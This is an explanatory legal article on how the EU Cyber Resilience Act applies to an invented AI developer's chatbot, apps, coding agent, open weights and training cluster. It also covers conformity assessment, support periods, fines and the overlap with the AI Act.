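Whether the Act covers software depends mainly on where the software runs. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the July guidance as excluding software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user", unless it is covered for another reason. An installed phone app is a product under the Act, but a web application used only through a browser generally isn't. Addleshaw Goddard adds that browser extensions are covered, while progressive web apps (websites that people can add to a home screen like an app) are not. Whether a chatbot is covered can therefore depend on how the developer packages it.

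Remote processing counts as part of a product if it takes place at a distance from the product, the product could not perform one of its functions (not necessarily the main one) without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or had it made to order. In the March draft, a manufacturer's own software still counts when it runs on rented servers, but the rented hardware does not. If the manufacturer relies on another company's ready-made online service, it has to treat that service like a bought-in component and check its security.

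A manufacturer's internal systems are not part of the product. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick says these include personnel systems, customer databases, the pipelines that build and test software, and the infrastructure that distributes security updates. The March draft had listed receiving updates as a function that remote processing can support, so a developer that planned from the draft may have treated too much of its infrastructure as part of the product.

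### Five cases

The table applies these rules to Fernhill, the invented developer.

| Case | Does the Act cover it? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot used in a browser | Generally not | The software runs on Fernhill's servers |
| Desktop or phone app that calls the same model | Yes, probably including the software that runs the model | The user installs the app, which can't answer without the model |
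| Command-line coding agent | Yes, if Fernhill supplies it commercially | It runs on the user's computer |
| Openly released weights | Unsettled | Whether weights are software, and whether the release is commercial |
| Training cluster | No | Fernhill supplies it to nobody, and the app works without it |

The browser chatbot is a service, and the Act's recitals leave cloud services of this kind to NIS2. Parts of the website can still come under the Act if an installed app needs them. The March draft gives the example of a sign-in page that issues the tokens a product needs to operate. If Fernhill's phone app sends users to such a page, the Act treats the page, but not the chat window, as part of the app.

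For the app, it is harder to say how much of what runs on Fernhill's servers counts as part of the product. The draft describes a banking app that sends requests to the bank's API, which consults the bank's ledger. The Commission counts the API as part of the product but not the ledger, because the ledger doesn't interact directly with the app. Fernhill could argue that its model is like the ledger, since requests reach it only through a gateway. But the model is more like the manufacturer's remote service in another example, which receives camera images from an industrial robot, works out where a part is and sends back commands. Without the model, the chat app can't perform its main function. The banking example is hard to reconcile with the Act's own definition, because a transfer can't go through without a ledger either.

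If the model's servers count as part of the product, the security requirements apply to the software on them, including the requirement to protect the confidentiality of data the product processes. An authority could argue that this requirement covers the copy of the weights on those servers. Fernhill could reply that the requirements exist to protect the product and its users, and recital 11 says they don't extend to risks to a manufacturer's network as a whole.

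A company that builds Fernhill's API into its own app is the manufacturer of that app, as CMS points out. The company has to check the API's security as it would a component's, so Fernhill will get questions about the Act even for a service the Act doesn't cover.

The coding agent runs on the user's computer, where it reads files and runs commands, so it is plainly software that the user operates. It is less clear whether the Act covers agents that developers give away with their source code. The Act largely exempts free and open-source software unless the publisher makes money from it. In the March draft's examples, a free VPN app (which routes a user's traffic through the provider's servers) is commercial if it lets users pay for extra servers, but a free command-line tool isn't, even if its publisher separately sells training in how to use it. An open-source agent that works only with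 a paid Fernhill subscription resembles the VPN app. One that works equally well with any company's model is harder to classify, particularly if most users choose Fernhill's.

Calling the agent a "preview" helps only temporarily, because the Act allows unfinished software on the market only for as long as it takes to test it and collect feedback. The manufacturer must also assess the risks before releasing it. A preview that has had paying customers for a year would be hard to defend on this basis.

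### Openly released weights

Suppose Fernhill puts the weights of an older model online for anyone to download. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic system that "consists of computer code". According to the March draft, this generally means either instructions that a processor executes directly or instructions written in a programming language. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads, so they fit neither description and look more like data, and recital 17 refers to "software and data" as different things.

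The opposing argument is that weights determine what an AI product does, as code does in an ordinary program. The program that loads the weights may be short and generic, and nearly everything the product can do, including anything harmful that someone trained into it, comes from the weights. If weights were only data, the most important part of an AI product would fall outside the definition whenever a developer supplied it separately.

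The narrower reading seems more likely for a file that contains only weights. Releases often contain more, such as code for running the model, which is software on any reading. Some model files can also contain executable code. CMS reports that researchers found around 100 models on one large repository that ran malicious code when loaded.

Even if the release is software, the Act applies only if Fernhill supplies it commercially. To qualify for the open-source exemption, the source code must be public and the licence must let everyone use, change and redistribute the software. A licence that bars large companies from using the model fails the second condition. A release of weights alone may fail the first, because a model's closest equivalent to source code is arguably its training code and data, which developers often keep private. Without the exemption, whether the Act applies depends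 on the general test of commercial activity, and a free release can count as commercial if Fernhill intends to make money through it.

Suppose the release does qualify as open source, and Fernhill also sells access to the same model through its API. Under the guidance, selling a paid edition does not by itself place a nearly identical free "community" edition on the market. The release seems closer to that case than to the VPN app, since someone who runs the downloaded weights on their own computer pays Fernhill nothing. It would be more like the VPN app if the download included a program that offered paid access to a larger model.

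Fernhill might still be an "open-source software steward", a company or foundation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, and some must report incidents. They may not use the CE marking, and the Act exempts them from its fines. A company that builds the free weights into a product it sells has all the duties of a manufacturer, including checking what it downloaded.

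### The training cluster

The cluster is the clearest of the five cases. Fernhill doesn't supply it to anyone, and customers' apps would keep working if it were destroyed. It also resembles the build pipelines that the guidance excludes. Someone could steal a checkpoint from the cluster without touching any product that the Act covers.

Although the cluster isn't part of the product, the Act affects it indirectly through the risk of tampering. A manufacturer has to take security risks into account when designing, developing and producing a product, and an intruder who poisons the training data can plant a flaw in every copy of the app. Fernhill should therefore cover this risk in the app's assessment.

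The answer could also change if the app let customers train their own version of the model. Training would then be one of the app's functions, and the software that carried it out would probably count as remote processing wherever it ran.

### When an update makes a new product

Under the guidance, each version of a downloadable program enters the market once, when the manufacturer first offers it. If Fernhill releases version 3.0 of its app in November 2027, it can still offer that version for download in 2028 without meeting the new product requirements for it. If Fernhill makes a "substantial modification", the modified app counts as a new product and needs its own assessment.

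The manufacturer has to assess whether an update is a substantial change. An update of any size is substantial if it changes the product's intended purpose or creates new ways to attack it that the original risk assessment didn't foresee. A security fix usually does neither, even if it rewrites a lot of code.

AI developers often replace their models, and the guidance's test treats these replacements differently depending on how they change the risks. A model that writes slightly better answers may hardly change the risks of Fernhill's app. But if the new model can also open files and run commands, a malicious document could make the app delete something, and Fernhill would need a new assessment unless it had planned for this change from the start. CMS regards fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, as a strong indicator of substantial modification. That seems too broad,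 because fine-tuning a model to use a different tone needn't affect security.

### How conformity is judged

The manufacturer first writes a risk assessment based on what the product is for and how people can be expected to use it. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the risk a company is willing to accept may differ from what the law requires, so Fernhill can't simply reuse the risk limit it chose for ISO/IEC 27001. According to Orrick, a manufacturer that can't reduce a risk far enough may have to change the product's design or purpose.

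Annex I of the Act contains the requirements, which are short and describe results rather than methods. The table shows how Fernhill might meet some of them for its coding agent.

| Requirement in Annex I | Possible measure for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at release | Scan the agent and its components before each release |
| Secure default settings | Ask the user before running a command, unless they switch this off |
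| Protection against unauthorised access | Store sign-in tokens in the operating system's protected storage |
| Limited attack surface | Block access to files outside the current project |
| Records of security-relevant activity | Log each command the agent runs |
| A software bill of materials, which lists the product's components | Generate the list automatically for every version |
| Security updates, generally free of charge | Offer fixes throughout the support period |

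The support period must be at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Fernhill may fix only the newest version if users can upgrade to it free of charge and without additional costs. According to Lewis Silkin, having to buy new hardware counts as an additional cost. If Fernhill sold an app that ran a small model on the user's laptop, and the next version needed a more powerful graphics chip, Fernhill would have to keep fixing the old version.

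Fernhill records all this in its technical documentation, with the test results and the reasons any requirement doesn't apply. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years after the product enters the market, or for the support period if that is longer.

A product's class determines who assesses its compliance. CMS explains that the class depends on the product's core functionality, meaning the features without which it couldn't serve its purpose. Extra functions don't change the class.

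| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most chat apps and coding agents | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Standalone browsers, password managers, general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes | The manufacturer, if it applies a suitable European standard, common specification or certification scheme; otherwise an independent body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine) | An independent body, or an EU certification scheme |
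| Critical | Smartcards, devices that protect cryptographic keys | An EU certification scheme; an independent body if no scheme applies |

Fernhill's chat app stays in the default class even if it can open web pages. A standalone browser with the chatbot built in would be in class I, and a voice assistant that mainly controls lights and locks at home probably would be too. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, important products that are free and open-source software may follow the default procedure, which lets manufacturers assess their own products.

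An independent body, which the Act calls a notified body, can examine the design of one product, and the manufacturer must then ensure that every copy matches it. Alternatively, the notified body can approve and supervise the manufacturer's quality system for designing, producing and maintaining its products.

The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which for software can appear on the declaration or on the product's website. For most AI apps, the marking will mean only that the developer has assessed its own product and takes legal responsibility for the result.

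### ISO/IEC 27001 and the missing product standards

Fernhill's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate gives its app no presumption of conformity. Under Article 27, that presumption comes from European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, specifications adopted by the Commission, or designated EU certification schemes. ISO/IEC 27001 is none of these. Its auditors also don't test whether a particular app is safe to install. A certified company that releases an app with a well-known flaw, which the Act does not allow, can keep its certificate if it corrects the process that let the flaw through.

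The March draft does list the certificate among the evidence a manufacturer can reuse in its assessment or when checking cloud suppliers, along with evidence that a supplier meets its detailed NIS2 duties. A company that builds Fernhill's API into a product could therefore accept the certificate as part of its checks, provided the certificate's scope includes the API.

European standards bodies are drafting roughly 41 standards for the Act at the Commission's request. Under a draft amendment from July 2026, the two core standards, on secure development and on handling vulnerabilities, were due by 31 October 2026. Standards for particular types of product are due by 31 December 2026, and the remaining general ones by 30 October 2027, six weeks before most of the Act applies. The presumption of conformity begins only when the EU cites a completed standard in the Official Journal, and as of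 27 July 2026 it had not cited any, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

A delay would matter little for Fernhill's chat app, which Fernhill can assess itself with or without a standard. It would matter more for a browser, which is a class I product. Without a suitable standard, specification or scheme, the manufacturer of a class I product needs a notified body unless the product is open source. Addleshaw Goddard advises booking one early because notified bodies have limited capacity.

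### Inspections and fines

National market surveillance authorities can ask for the technical documentation, test a product and order the manufacturer to fix it. If that fails, they can restrict sales or have the product withdrawn or recalled. For an app, withdrawal would mean removing it from app stores and download pages. Nobody has to approve a default-class product before release, so an authority may first look at it after something has gone wrong.

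The Act sets three levels of fine. Each level has two amounts, and the higher one applies. The last column assumes that Fernhill has a worldwide turnover of €800 million.

| Infringement | Highest fine | For Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Failing the Annex I requirements or a manufacturer's main duties, including reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | €20 million |
| Breaking most other rules, such as those on documentation and the CE marking | €10 million or 2% | €16 million |
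| Giving authorities or notified bodies false or incomplete information | €5 million or 1% | €8 million |

### Products that are also high-risk AI systems

Some products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as recruitment. Suppose Fernhill sells an installed program that ranks job applicants. Article 15 of the AI Act requires such a system to be accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the program is deemed to meet the security requirement if it and Fernhill's procedures satisfy Annex I and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Fernhill still has to show that the program is accurate and robust. Article 12 does not cover the AI Act's separate duty to secure the most capable general-purpose models.

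Normally the manufacturer follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws. For recruitment software, that means assessing its own product. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act makes an exception so that riskier products can't avoid an independent check this way. For example, a closed-source exam browser that uses AI to detect cheating is a high-risk system, which its developer could assess alone under the AI Act. But it is also a class I product under the Cyber Resilience Act, so a notified body has to assess its security unless the developer fully applies a suitable standard, specification or certification scheme.

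Under the European Commission's amended timetable for the AI Act, the duties for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and exams, start on 2 December 2027, nine days before Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies. A developer that releases its product in between has to meet Article 15 of the AI Act without the Article 12 shortcut. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as machinery, the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028. A machine that the Cyber Resilience Act covers may therefore have to meet that Act's security requirements almost eight months before the AI Act's.
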